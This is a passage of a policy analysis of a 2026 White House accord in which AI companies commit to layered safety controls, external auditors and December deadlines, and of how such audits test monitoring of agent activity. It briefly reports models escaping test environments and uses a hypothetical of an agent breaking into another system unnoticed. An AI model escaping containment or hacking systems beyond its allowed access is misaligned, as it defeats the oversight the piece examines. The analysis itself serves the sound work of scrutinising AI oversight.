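While Congress was stuck, the administration turned to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published safety frameworks, are not signatories.

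The accord followed a series of incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Three of the six signatories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had disclosed such incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The text commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

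1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
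4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer is a useful addition to the third. The Belfer Center researchers studied serious findings and found no public evidence that companies had acted on most of them. The accord would make a named group of directors responsible for ensuring that someone acts on such findings. However, none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, so outsiders might be no better able to tell whether the company had acted on them.

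Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, and promise to carry them out either way.

Even the people who arranged the accord reacted to it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Trump seemed unsure about outside scrutiny, and told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which is roughly what an auditor would have to do under the third layer.

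Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. Duball quotes him arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. A voluntary audit doesn't rule out any of these, but a government that believes companies are policing themselves may feel less need to legislate.

### The dates agreed in December

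The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the companies and agreed on deadlines with them. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. The December list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on the September list. Both are Musk companies.

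| What each company should have | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own team watching over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

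The last commitment is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date.

The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and the board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so the committee would probably have to rely on the company's own account and, at most, the auditor's early impressions.

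The pledge sets no deadline for the audit itself. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet its commitment and still have no audit report a year later. In January it should be possible to check whether all six companies have hired an auditor. If they have, that would show they had acted on the pledge, but it would not be evidence that anyone had examined a safeguard.

The dates give journalists and legislators something definite to ask about, and the accord may produce results sooner than the Illinois law, whose audit duty starts a year later. The accord also covers Nvidia, which is better known for chips than for frontier models. But a signatory that finds the auditor too intrusive can end the contract, and nobody has the power under the accord to stop it.

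### Who counts as an independent auditor?

In November, Avani Desai argued in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the third layer has a gap because the accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same pledge with assessments of very different quality.

Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring such firms more business and keep out some competitors. Still, her description of the gap fits the text, which specifies only an "independent external auditor or evaluator".

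She gives the example of a firm that examines controls it helped to design. The accord does not rule this out. It also does not rule out an auditor who agrees to examine only a small part of a company's safeguards and issues a favourable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system.

The wording leaves room for very different auditors. Anthropic might count its existing arrangement with METR, while OpenAI might count its arrangement with Transluce, which has much narrower access, or even with Goodfire, whose work is closer to consulting. A company could also hire an accounting firm with strict independence rules and little knowledge of frontier AI. Each choice might satisfy the promise to hire an outside auditor, so a reader would learn very little from the fact that all six companies had kept it.

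Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the quality of auditors' work. She also wants reports to state what the assessor left out. Brundage and colleagues, who came from AI safety research rather than the assurance industry, proposed most of these measures too, so her recommendations are harder to dismiss as self-interested. Her interest may matter more on accreditation, because existing schemes favour firms that are already accredited. She accepts that assurance professionals need to work alongside technical evaluators.

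The commitments that the White House announced four weeks after her article set a date for hiring an auditor but still did not specify the auditor's qualifications.

### What the auditor compares the company with

As an example with invented figures, suppose that two developers use AI agents internally and that reviewing the agents' activity improves safety. Company X promises to review 5% of the activity and does so. Company Y promises to review all of it but reviews only 60%. An outside standard, if there were one, might require 50%.

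| What the auditor tests | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company follows its own policy | Passes | Fails |
| Whether its controls work as the company intended | Passes | Fails |
| Whether it meets the outside standard of 50% | Fails | Passes |

On Akerman's reading, the Illinois audits belong in the first row. The state would fine Y even though it reviews twelve times as much activity as X. Y could avoid a fine next year by promising less. An auditor could discourage this by reporting every promise the company had weakened since the last audit and every promise too vague to check.

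The accord's third layer belongs in the second row, because its auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what that intention is. This test can be stricter than the first in one respect. If X's reviewers looked at 5% of the activity but failed to recognise an agent breaking into another system, X would have kept its promise, but the auditor could still conclude that the control didn't work.

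Independent verification can reach the third row if the verifiers apply standards the developer didn't write. A federal scheme that certified companies against their own frameworks would put them back in the first row, possibly with protection from lawsuits.

The accord could also move towards an outside standard. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and update safety standards and best practices, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning their own standards body. If the six companies agreed on a common minimum, an auditor could hold X to it, and different companies' results would become easier to compare. But companies that write their own minimum have an obvious reason to choose one they all already meet. California's working groups could include people without that interest if the state chooses members accordingly.
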